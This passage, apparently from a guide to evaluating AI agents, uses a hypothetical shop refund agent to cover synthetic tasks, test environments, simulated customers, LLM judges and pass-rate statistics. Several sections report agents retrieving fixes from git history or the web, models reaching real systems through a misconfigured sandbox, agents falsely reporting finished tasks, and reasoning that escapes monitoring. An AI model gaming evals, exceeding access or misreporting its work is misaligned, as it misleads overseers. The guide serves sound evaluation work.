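Real failures are scarce before launch, so many teams also use synthetic tasks written by a language model. Asking a model for 100 refund requests usually produces many versions of the same polite complaint. Husain and Shankar instead list the dimensions along which requests differ, combine their values, and have a model write a message for each combination. For the refund agent, a team might use four refund reasons, three delivery dates, three customer types and two order sizes, which gives 72 combinations.

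One of these might involve an angry customer with a large order and a leaking item that was delivered 29 days ago. The team knows the delivery date and the price because it chose them, so code can often calculate the correct refund. But the method only covers dimensions that somebody thought of. If nobody lists "gift bought by someone else", none of the 72 tasks will test it. The mix is also artificial. A third of these customers may be angry when only a twentieth of real ones are, so a 70% pass rate on these tasks doesn't mean the agent handles 70% of real conversations.

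Synthetic tasks need checking for the same reasons as handwritten ones. In *EvoProbe*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models write cybersecurity tasks and screened each one in three stages. They first started the task's environment and ran its reference solution to confirm that the scoring worked. They then dropped tasks that a chosen model could already solve completely. Finally, agents looked for inconsistencies and unintended shortcuts. People checked those findings, had faulty tasks revised, and decided which tasks to keep.

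They kept 66 of 169 candidates, but the design allowed only one task per category from each model in each round, so that fraction doesn't measure how many of the generated tasks were good. The difficulty filter makes sense for a capability eval, but a regression eval needs the easy refund requests that the shop's customers make every day.

### The environment

An agent changes its environment as it works, so each trial needs its own. For the refund agent, the environment consists of a database of invented customers and orders, working copies of the five tools, the refund policy, and a customer to talk to. Arize describes a startup whose agent repaired faults in large computer systems. The team asked Buleandra whether there was a shortcut for building its test environment, but there wasn't one. It had to build a simulated system, fill it with realistic data, reproduce real breakdowns, and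 make it possible to return everything to a known point in time.

Every trial has to start from the same clean state. Anthropic warns that trials that share files, stored data or a memory limit can fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. The usual statistics are then misleading because they treat trials as independent, so ten failures caused by one full disk count as ten separate failures instead of one. When the shop runs several trials at once, each needs its own copy of the database, or two agents may try to refund the same kettle.

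The current date is part of the state too. The kettle in the example task arrived 12 days ago, and the database stores that as a calendar date. If the test environment uses the real clock, 19 days after somebody writes the task the kettle will have arrived 31 days ago, and the correct answer will have changed from a refund to a refusal. To prevent this, the team can set the environment's clock to a fixed date or recalculate the delivery date for each trial.

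The test tools should have the same descriptions, error messages and gaps as the real ones. If an engineer built a test version of the order lookup that included the delivery date, which the real one lacks, the agent would correctly refuse late refunds in the eval but keep paying them in the shop.

The rest of the harness should also match production. Anthropic advises that the agent in the eval should work roughly the same way as the one customers use. Small differences can matter a lot. If the live harness drops old messages after 20 turns to save money and the eval's version keeps them all, only the live agent will lose the record that it has already checked a customer's identity. The simplest way to avoid this is to run the production code in the eval and replace only the database and the payment service.

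### Simulated customers

Most tests can't replay the customer's lines from a recorded conversation, because the next line no longer fits once the agent asks a question that the original agent didn't. Evals of conversational agents therefore often use a second language model to play the user, as τ-bench does. Anthropic also uses simulated users to test its models for harmful behaviour in long conversations where the user puts the model under pressure.

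The shop's instructions to the simulated customer should state the complaint, what the customer knows, what to reveal only if asked, and when to give up. For the late-refund task, they might tell the customer to insist that the parcel came last week and to threaten a bad review if the agent refuses. Without such instructions, the model playing the customer may well give the order number, the date and the reason in its first message, which makes the agent's job much easier than it is with real people.

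A simulated customer can also ruin a trial by not following its instructions. If it asks for a refund on the mugs too and the agent obliges, the database will be wrong even though the agent made no mistake. If this happened in 5% of trials, a perfect agent would score 95%, and its chance of passing three trials in a row would be 0.95³, or about 86%. The team should read the customer's side of failed trials as carefully as the agent's, and rerun those in which the customer broke its instructions.

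Simulated customers are good for checking the same situation repeatedly, but they give weak evidence about how real people will behave. The shop can compare simulated conversations with real ones for length, tone and the share of customers who give up halfway, and adjust the simulated customers' instructions where the conversations differ.

### When the answer is lying around

Agents sometimes find a task's answer by searching their surroundings, as in the Claude trials where the model read the version history of earlier trials. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has measured how much such leaks can matter, and Jain describes the measurement in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Many coding evals ask an agent to fix a bug that the project's programmers fixed long ago, so the fix may be on the public web or in the project's git history, the saved record of its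 changes.

Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks, without telling it which had passed. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and searched the git history in 9%.

The company then built a stricter environment by deleting the project's history before each trial and blocking the internet, except for sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that a leak can have little effect on scores until a newer model is better at exploiting it.

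Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, since programmers also look things up on the web. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompts, and that the maintainers of the related SWE-bench have since removed the future history from their environments. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes a private benchmark of its own, but its model also had the largest drop in the study.

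Isolation also protects systems outside the test. In 2026, testers running cybersecurity evals told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, as Anthropic explained in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and traces them to a fault in an outside organisation's test environment. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

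The network has to block the model's connection, because telling a model that it is offline doesn't disconnect it. Somebody also has to confirm from inside the environment that the block works. The shop would have a similar accident if its test refund tool still had the password to the real payment account. The eval would pass, but the tool would send $64 of real money to strangers.

### Nine points of progress that mostly vanished

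A fault in the environment can also look like an improvement in the agent. When Buleandra tested a new model on an eval for an AI data analyst, the model beat its predecessor by nine points. According to Arize, Buleandra read the transcripts before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers. The new model often added a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its SQL database queries. This is a reasonable habit, but in this eval it happened to avoid a defect in the harness that the older model kept hitting. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

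More trials would not have exposed the problem, because the new model did pass more often and would have done so in every repetition. Buleandra found the cause by comparing the two models' transcripts. Teams can do the same for any large change in a score by listing the tasks whose results changed, finding the step where the two transcripts diverge, and asking whether the difference would matter outside the eval.

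### How much the hardware matters

Even without bugs or leaks, the same agent can score differently on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processor power. Anthropic ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score was six points higher without limits than under strict enforcement.

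Two effects produced the gap. Each trial runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment, and under strict enforcement the system stopped any container that exceeded its limit, even briefly. These infrastructure errors disrupted 5.8% of trials. Tripling the limit reduced that to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

Extra resources began to help agents solve tasks once they exceeded three times the recommended amount. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost four. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages, which uses up all the memory under tight limits. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Which model scores higher therefore depends partly on the limit.

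The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power. Across 227 problems with ten trials each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises doubting any lead of under three points on a coding leaderboard unless the competitors' setups are documented and match. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this.

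For its own evals, a team can set a guaranteed allowance and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. Anthropic suggests choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

The refund agent needs little memory, so its infrastructure problems are more likely to come from a slow model service or a database that fails to start. Arize recommends logs that separate such faults from the agent's mistakes. Dropping every crashed trial from the score can make the agent look better than it is. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, so removing them would have raised the success rate. The shop should repeat crashed trials and report how many there were. To test how the agent handles a payment outage, it can write a task in which the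 payment service fails on purpose.

Sometimes an evaluation doesn't run every task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Scores on different subsets of the same benchmark are not quite comparable.

### Can a coding agent write the eval?

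Building the tasks and the test environment takes a lot of work, and coding agents are good at writing test code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could do this work instead of people. The researchers, at Amazon's cloud business AWS, collected 20 agents for jobs such as hotel search, trip planning and processing medical documents. Each agent came with five test scenarios and two requests for an eval, one generic ("evaluate this agent") and one specific, for a total of 40 evals per method.

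The researchers compared five methods for building evals, most of them based on the coding agent Claude Code. Their own system, EvalAgent, adds reusable code, up-to-date documentation for the software libraries involved, and instructions for designing an eval. They mainly measured how often the resulting eval ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt. An eval failed if it crashed, gave every trial the same score, or ran on made-up data.

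| Method, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evals that worked at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| One prompt containing the code and traces | 17.5% |
| Coding agent with the source code only | 60% |
| Coding agent with code and traces | 35% |
| Coding agent with code and traces, planning first | 30% |
| EvalAgent | 65% |

Traces made the evals better but harder to write. A judge model compared pairs of evals and favoured those written with traces over those written from source code alone in 73% to 77% of cases, counting a tie as half a win. The evals written with traces did best on the relevance of what they measured, since traces show what the agent actually did. But only 35% of them worked at the first attempt, compared with 60% of those written from source code alone, partly because traces are hard to parse with code. The 60% is somewhat inflated, because some of those evals ran on simple stand-ins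 and didn't test the agent's real behaviour.

Without guidance, the coding agents tended to create too many metrics, in some setups 12 or more per agent, and many of these measured speed or length. They also often planned a careful assessment but then wrote code that counted keywords. One such eval scored travel itineraries by looking for action words, so "the museum was closed" counted as much as a detailed plan for a visit.

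EvalAgent produced 26 working evals out of 40, compared with 24 for the coding agent that saw only source code. The rise from 17.5% to 65% that Zhou and colleagues present is relative to the single prompt. The better case for EvalAgent is the quality of its evals. In 79.5% of comparisons, three human experts preferred them to those of the coding agent that planned first, and the judge model picked the same overall winner as the human majority in 39 of 40 cases.

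The study has no answer key showing what a correct eval of each agent would conclude. An eval could run smoothly, look sensible to an expert and still pass the wrong trials. The experiments also began with traces the researchers had already collected, so they didn't test whether a coding agent can build a realistic environment, which is often harder. The coding agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet 4.5 came from one small programming mistake, and fixing it would have raised the success rate to about 87.5%.

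For now, the shop could reasonably let a coding agent write the database checks and the code that reads the traces, but someone who knows the refund policy should still decide what counts as a pass.

### Tools

Teams can write an eval harness themselves or adopt one. Harbor, an open-source harness, runs agents in containers and has a standard task format. As Guo and colleagues use it, a task is a folder with a written instruction, an environment, a script that scores the result, and a script that carries out the reference solution. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also comes in this format. Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize's products combine evals with monitoring of live traffic, and a company can run Langfuse on its own machines. Anthropic advises picking a framework quickly and putting the effort into tasks and graders, since no framework can make up for poor tasks.

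OpenAI is closing its hosted Evals platform and now recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. It announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo. By mid-November, OpenAI listed the old platform as read-only. The day after the planned shutdown, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described the closure as scheduled.

OpenAI's migration guide has users recreate their prompts, test cases and graders by hand in Promptfoo, which keeps an eval in a file alongside the application's code. OpenAI (2026) warns that scores may not match exactly and advises teams to validate each recreated grader, especially an LLM judge, before relying on it to catch regressions. Gonzales points out that a release process may keep reporting a pass after its tests have stopped running. The shop can guard against this by making its release process fail unless it receives a fresh result for every task.

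## How is an agent's work graded, and when can the grade be trusted?

A trial of the refund agent produces a trace and a final database, which a grader turns into a score. Anthropic advises teams to grade with code wherever it works, with an LLM judge where a task needs more flexibility, and with people sparingly, mainly to check the other graders.

| Grader | What it can check for the shop | Cost | Typical error |
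|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether exactly one refund of $64 exists, and whether the identity check came first | Programming time, then almost nothing | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| LLM judge | Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly | Often under a cent per trace with a small model | Passes a smooth conversation that contains a wrong action |
| Person | Whether a refusal was reasonable where the policy is unclear | Minutes of skilled time per trace | Disagrees with other people, and gets tired |

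Grading code applies its rule literally and repeats the same mistake every time. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) searched the conversations of a Chinese-language business-analysis agent for 人工 ("human"), and 87% of the hits came from 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), which begins with the same two characters. Code also misses any quality that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm.

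An LLM judge is cheap enough to read every conversation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, read 2,160 customer-service conversations twice each, along with the company's policy, for $5.10. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need 180 hours to read them all once.

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking other graders, but people disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), graduate students labeled 931 traces of agents operating phones as successes or failures. On average, two students agreed on 88.4% of the traces. METR uses reviewers only for doubtful cases. Models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring, and several people then check those runs and decide the score.

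### Outcome or path?

Many teams want to check that the agent called the right tools in the right order. Anthropic found such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, and it generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) supports this with results from a simulated refund desk that has a fixed script for handling each request correctly. A rule that required the script's tool order raised no false alarms on scripted runs, but with a model-driven agent it flagged 27 of 47 runs that had passed all the other rules.

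Outcome grading can miss a skipped step. In some runs at the same desk, Mohammadi removed the eligibility check before a full-price refund. The customer was entitled to the money, so the amount and the final reply were exactly the same as in a correct run.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) estimated how often this happens on τ-bench. They ran three models and checked the trials that the benchmark had passed for violations such as forbidden actions, false statements about the policy and ignored customer preferences. They found violations in 27% to 78% of the passes, depending on the model and the type of business. When they counted those trials as failures, the share of tasks on which a model succeeded in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%, and the ranking of the models changed.

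The range probably overstates the danger, though even the low end is too high for a shop that pays out money. GPT-5 labelled the violations, which include unanswered questions as well as broken refund rules. The researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring.

The shop can grade the outcome and add a few rules about the path, limited to steps that every correct path must include or avoid. For example, it can require the agent to check identity before refunding, but it shouldn't require the agent to look up the order before reading the policy, because a careful human clerk could do these in either order. The rules can be very simple. Im compared only whether a task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. This caught all 11 forbidden changes that human annotators had confirmed in a sample of 120 conversations.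 But somebody has to record in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the comparison doesn't distinguish a $64 refund from an $82 one.

### Partial credit, and one judge per criterion

Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't complete the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet a pass-or-fail score marks both as failures. Suppose the shop gives a quarter of a point each for checking identity, finding the order, getting the customer's confirmation and refunding the right amount. An agent that completes every step except the refund scores 0.75.

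But so does an agent that does everything except check identity. The shop should therefore fail any trial that breaks a mandatory rule, and use partial credit to see how far failed trials got. Anthropic calls this combination a hybrid score.

The work of LLM judges needs to be divided in a similar way. Anthropic suggests writing a clear rubric for each quality and using a separate judge for each, with the option to answer "Unknown" when the trace doesn't contain enough information. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build your evaluation pipeline*, adds that separate calls can reduce invented findings because each judge grades only one quality. It also tells teams to record an error, not a fail, when the judge's model is unavailable.

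Ren and Ahn found some evidence that models grade more consistently when asked narrow questions. Two Claude models graded the same 259 answers, first with a yes-or-no checklist and then with an overall score from 1 to 5. Real differences between the answers accounted for 86% of the variation in the checklist scores and 81% in the overall scores. The advantage was larger when the models classified how a conversation had gone. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (κ), where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 when fixed rules derived the label from small factual judgments and 0.63 when the models chose the label directly. This consistency doesn't show that the grades are right, since two models from the same company may share the same mistakes.

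The criteria also have to cover the failures that occur. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its judge scored only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice and personalised the conversation. Human reviewers found 30 recurring failure patterns, and half of them, such as losing track of the cart, fitted none of these criteria. In its free-text notes, the judge described a cart or order-confirmation fault 114 times, but filed 113 of them under brand voice.

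The agent's automatic quality gate caught two of nine failure patterns in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another. The gate didn't use the judge's scores, only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so these figures reflect how the company connected its software more than what the judge could detect. The shop can avoid both problems by taking its criteria from error analysis and planting a known failure to confirm that it blocks a release.

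### Validating a judge

Suppose the shop writes a judge for a single criterion, whether the agent promised the customer anything that the policy doesn't support. Before relying on it, the team has to measure its mistakes. Husain and Shankar's instructions for coding agents include a routine for this, which Husain and Shankar describe as calibrating judges against human labels. For the shop, it could go as follows:

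1. The head of support reads 200 traces and labels each one pass or fail, with a short reason and without seeing the judge's verdict.
2. The team puts a few of these traces into the judge's prompt as examples.
3. It runs the judge on another 80 or so and rewrites the prompt where the verdicts differ from the labels.
4. It runs the finished judge once on the last 100, which nobody has used to write the prompt.

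The last group has to be separate because a judge can easily reproduce labels that are in its own prompt, and every rewrite fits the prompt more closely to the traces that led to the change. If the team changes the judge after seeing the final result, it needs new traces for the next test.

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true passes that it passes, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of true failures that it fails. If the 100 test traces contain 50 of each, and the judge passes 45 of the true passes and fails 40 of the true failures, its TPR is 0.90 and its TNR is 0.80.

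A judge can agree with the human most of the time and still miss every bad conversation. Suppose 90% of the shop's real conversations are fine. The judge above would agree with the head of support on 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 89%, of them. A judge that passed everything without reading it would agree on 90%, but its TNR would be 0.

A judge's alarms are also hard to trust when failures are rare. In Mohammadi's tests, the best judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of the judge's alarms could be correct. A team that wants to block live refunds on a judge's verdict needs to test the judge on many more than 100 clean runs.

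### Correcting the score

A judge with known error rates gives a biased score, but the team can correct it. Let θ be the true pass rate. The judge passes most of the true passes and, by mistake, some of the true failures, so the pass rate it reports is

observed rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for θ gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If the shop's judge passes 78% of the traces, the true pass rate is (0.78 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.58 / 0.70, or about 83%.

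Here the judge underestimates the agent's pass rate. With these error rates, it would overestimate any true pass rate below 67% and underestimate any above that. It also multiplies every difference in true pass rate by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.70 here. If the team raises the agent's true pass rate from 73% to 83%, the measured rate rises only from about 71% to 78%.

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, since the team only has estimates of TPR and TNR. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

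[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of traces the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true failures and true passes with human labels. Suppose the judge graded 400 traces. The raw 78% has a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. With 50 labelled traces of each kind, the corrected 83% has a margin of about 12 points. Most of that comes from the uncertain TPR, so the team would gain most by labelling more true passes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

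The judge may not be worth using for a single measurement. If the head of support instead graded 100 random traces and passed 83, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The judge becomes worthwhile when the team can reuse it on thousands of traces and many versions of the agent.

But reuse assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on every version. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, one corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the agent traces it reads, so a team can't generally reuse one agent's rates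 for another. Its proposed method still needs testing on real agents with live judges. As a simple precaution, the shop should label some traces from each new version before it applies the old correction.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the shop's judge passed every trace, the corrected rate would be 0.80 / 0.70, or 114%. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a gate reports no failures, no correction can recover the true rate.

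### What judges miss in agent traces

Im's study shows that a judge can be consistent but inaccurate. GPT-4.1 mini judged conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, in which the agents were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The judge gave the same verdict twice for 98.2% of the conversations, but it passed 929 of the 1,007 that had failed the benchmark.

To find out whether the benchmark or the judge was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by whether the agent had handled the request correctly, without seeing any grader's verdict. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels agreed with the benchmark in 82% of cases and with the judge in 58%. A grader that passed every conversation would have agreed with them in 57%. These figures imply that the judge had a TPR of about 97% and a TNR of about 8%. TPR + TNR − 1 is therefore roughly 0.04, so correcting the judge's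 score would multiply any error in it more than twentyfold.

The judge also passed all 11 of the forbidden database changes. Adding the full transcript or the policy document helped little, and the judge still passed at least ten in every combination. The strongest model Im tried as a judge passed six. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the annotators considered correct. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the main judge was a small, old model. Still, these results are a good reason not to let an LLM judge decide whether a refund was allowed when code can check the database.

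A judge's accuracy depends on what it reads and how it is instructed. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs, each by planting one fault in a correct run, and compared them with 100 clean runs. One judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model read the whole trace and was instructed to check each step, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged no clean runs.

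The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi planted four invented promises in the replies, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts cost more and did not measurably improve the results. The planted faults were tidier than most real ones, which may partly explain why this judge did so much better than Im's.

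Cutting a long text to save money can hide faults from the judge. Ren and Ahn's first judge received only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text, and found no contradictions in 90% of the reports. When the researchers gave it the full text of 20 reports, it found contradictions in 19.

Other studies report further weaknesses in LLM judges. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a bias towards longer traces, whether or not the extra steps are useful, and a tendency to miss calls to tools that don't exist or calls with wrong arguments. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that LLM judges fail to recognise "false success", in which an agent reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. One line of code can catch this when the refund agent tells a customer that the money is on its way but never calls the refund tool.

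Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models on their 931 phone traces. The judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of them. A simple method that showed the model 48 screenshots did as well as or better than most of the more elaborate methods. With GPT-5 mini, it used about a sixth as many tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for) as its closest competitor. In the hardest cases, one model tended to fail good runs while another tended to pass bad ones, so a team that changes its judge's model may see scores change even if the agent hasn't. If the team also uses the judge to reward an agent during training, the judge's errors affect the agent itself, as a later section explains.

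### Small trained judges

A team can also train a small model as a judge, which makes grading cheaper and lets the team control when the judge changes. The evidence on how well trained judges grade agent traces is limited and not very encouraging. Wang and colleagues tested a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces of agents using websites. On phone traces, it was less accurate than every other judge in the study. This result doesn't show how accurate the judge would be on website traces, which it was trained to grade.

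Small models without special training can do even worse. Mohammadi's smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean runs. A shop with several thousand labelled refund traces could reasonably try training its own judge, but would have to validate it on fresh traces, just as it would a prompted large model. Fiedler notes that judges remain inaccurate even after researchers fine-tune them to match human labels.

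### Criteria drift

People change their minds while they grade, so the human labels aren't as fixed as the discussion above assumes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often work out their criteria only by grading.

Suppose the head of support is labelling traces for the judge that checks for unsupported promises. In trace 25, the agent tells a customer that the money "should be there soon". The head of support decides that this counts as a promise, then remembers passing two similar messages earlier. The first 24 labels followed a different rule, so a judge that applies either rule consistently will disagree with some of the labels. The team has to write down the new rule and recheck the earlier traces.

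Later work shows that writing down a rule may not be enough. When Im and the other annotator first labelled whether agents had complied with the policy, they agreed on 65% of conversations. They then decided that an agent complied if the final state followed the policy, even if the agent had corrected a mistake along the way, and independently labelled everything again. Agreement rose to 74%. But κ, which adjusts for chance agreement, stayed at only 0.306, because both annotators were now answering "compliant" more often and so were more likely to agree by chance. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussing the evidence case by case.

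Ren and Ahn handled unstable criteria by removing them. One of their models found overclaiming (claims beyond the evidence) in 53 cases and the other in 15, so they dropped it from the analysis until they had a better definition. This and similar removals cut the number of sessions flagged for a conduct problem from 63 to 14, though the agent had not changed. The remaining score is more repeatable, but it leaves out a fault that customers might care about a great deal. For a criterion like that, the shop would do better to keep a person reading a sample of traces while it improves the definition.

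### When the agent is right and the grader is wrong

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when Claude Code replaced the team's standard harness. Fixes to the grading and tasks then raised it to 95%.

The benchmark's builders ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those runs predicted, to allow for rounding and random variation. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so the grader counted even a tiny rounding difference as an error. Some instructions also had more than one valid reading, and the grader accepted only one. The team checked eight affected answers by hand and passed them all. It removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

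Nobody had noticed these faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. A grader that wrongly rejects correct answers has little visible effect on scores when agents rarely answer correctly. The shop should therefore reread the failed traces whenever it adopts a much stronger model, even if it validated the graders a year ago.

When a task's instructions don't match its grader, an agent can score better by ignoring the instructions. Anthropic reports that METR found this problem in several tasks in its time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete. The tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models such as Claude that stopped at the stated score failed, and models that ignored the instruction did better. The shop would make the same mistake if it told the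 agent to refund "up to $100" but its grader accepted only amounts below $100.

These errors all made agents look worse, which gives a model's developer a good reason to investigate. Errors that make agents look better attract less attention. The CORE-Bench team mentions that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. A team that reads only failed traces would miss such a fault, so it should read some passing traces too.

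### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Traces are becoming less informative about how a model reasons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including models' tendency to write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

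Working out why an agent refunded $82 for a $64 kettle takes far less than 40 minutes of thought. A capable model could choose the wrong amount without writing out its reasoning, and a judge grading whether the agent "considered the 30-day limit" could fail an agent that considered it but didn't write about it. The tool calls and the database still record what the agent did, so the shop can check that it looked up the delivery date before issuing the refund. The shop can also rerun the task with a different date to see whether the decision changes.

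## How can a team tell whether a change helped?

Suppose the shop's eval has grown to 100 tasks, with graders the team trusts. The current refund agent, version A, passes 70 of them. Someone rewrites its instructions, and the new version, B, passes 76. B may be better, or the higher score may be due to chance.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary by chance. The study ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Although nothing changed between runs, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

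Lowering a model's temperature, the setting for how randomly it picks each token, doesn't make an agent repeatable. In one pair of trials at temperature zero, the same model wrote the same 93 tokens before the wording diverged slightly. The agent then searched a single file in one trial and put the fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also make an agent worse. One configuration solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

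### Once in three, or three times in three

The team doesn't know the agent's true pass rate, so it has to estimate pass@k (at least one of k trials succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) from its trials. If it runs n trials of a task and c of them pass, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The team then averages each estimate over all tasks. If the kettle task passes in 8 of 10 trials, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Simply cubing 0.8 gives 51%, and that shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

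pass@k suits products that can make several attempts and keep a good one, such as a coding tool that runs the project's tests on each attempt. Without a reliable way to pick out the good attempt, the user doesn't get the benefit that pass@k measures. Anthropic notes that even for coding, teams often care most about the first try. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service, suits agents that act once, for real.

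Pass^3 should be calculated for each task and then averaged, because pass rates differ between tasks. Suppose the refund agent passes 75% of trials overall. If every task has that same pass rate, pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. If half the tasks always pass and the other half pass half the time, the average is still 75%, but pass^3 is (1 + 0.5³)/2, or 56%. Cubing the overall average would give 42% in both cases.

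With real agents the error can be much larger. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested passed 34.4% of trials. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed about 0.5% of them in all five trials. The actual figure was 15.5%, because some tasks were easy for it and many were nearly impossible.

The two imaginary refund agents each fail one in four customers. But if an agent's failures are concentrated in half the tasks, the shop can send those kinds of request to a human and leave the rest to the agent.

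Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good, since an agent can fail every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 15 of 48 tasks in one category on all three attempts and 26 at least once, so 11 tasks gave mixed results. In another category of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is its pass rate. A task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always passes, while the kettle task, at 75%, scores 0.25. The researchers tested 15 models and found that reliability, which includes this consistency score, had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

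### The error in a single pass rate

Miller treats an eval's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of tasks that the team could have written. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For n tasks with one trial each and a pass rate of p, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

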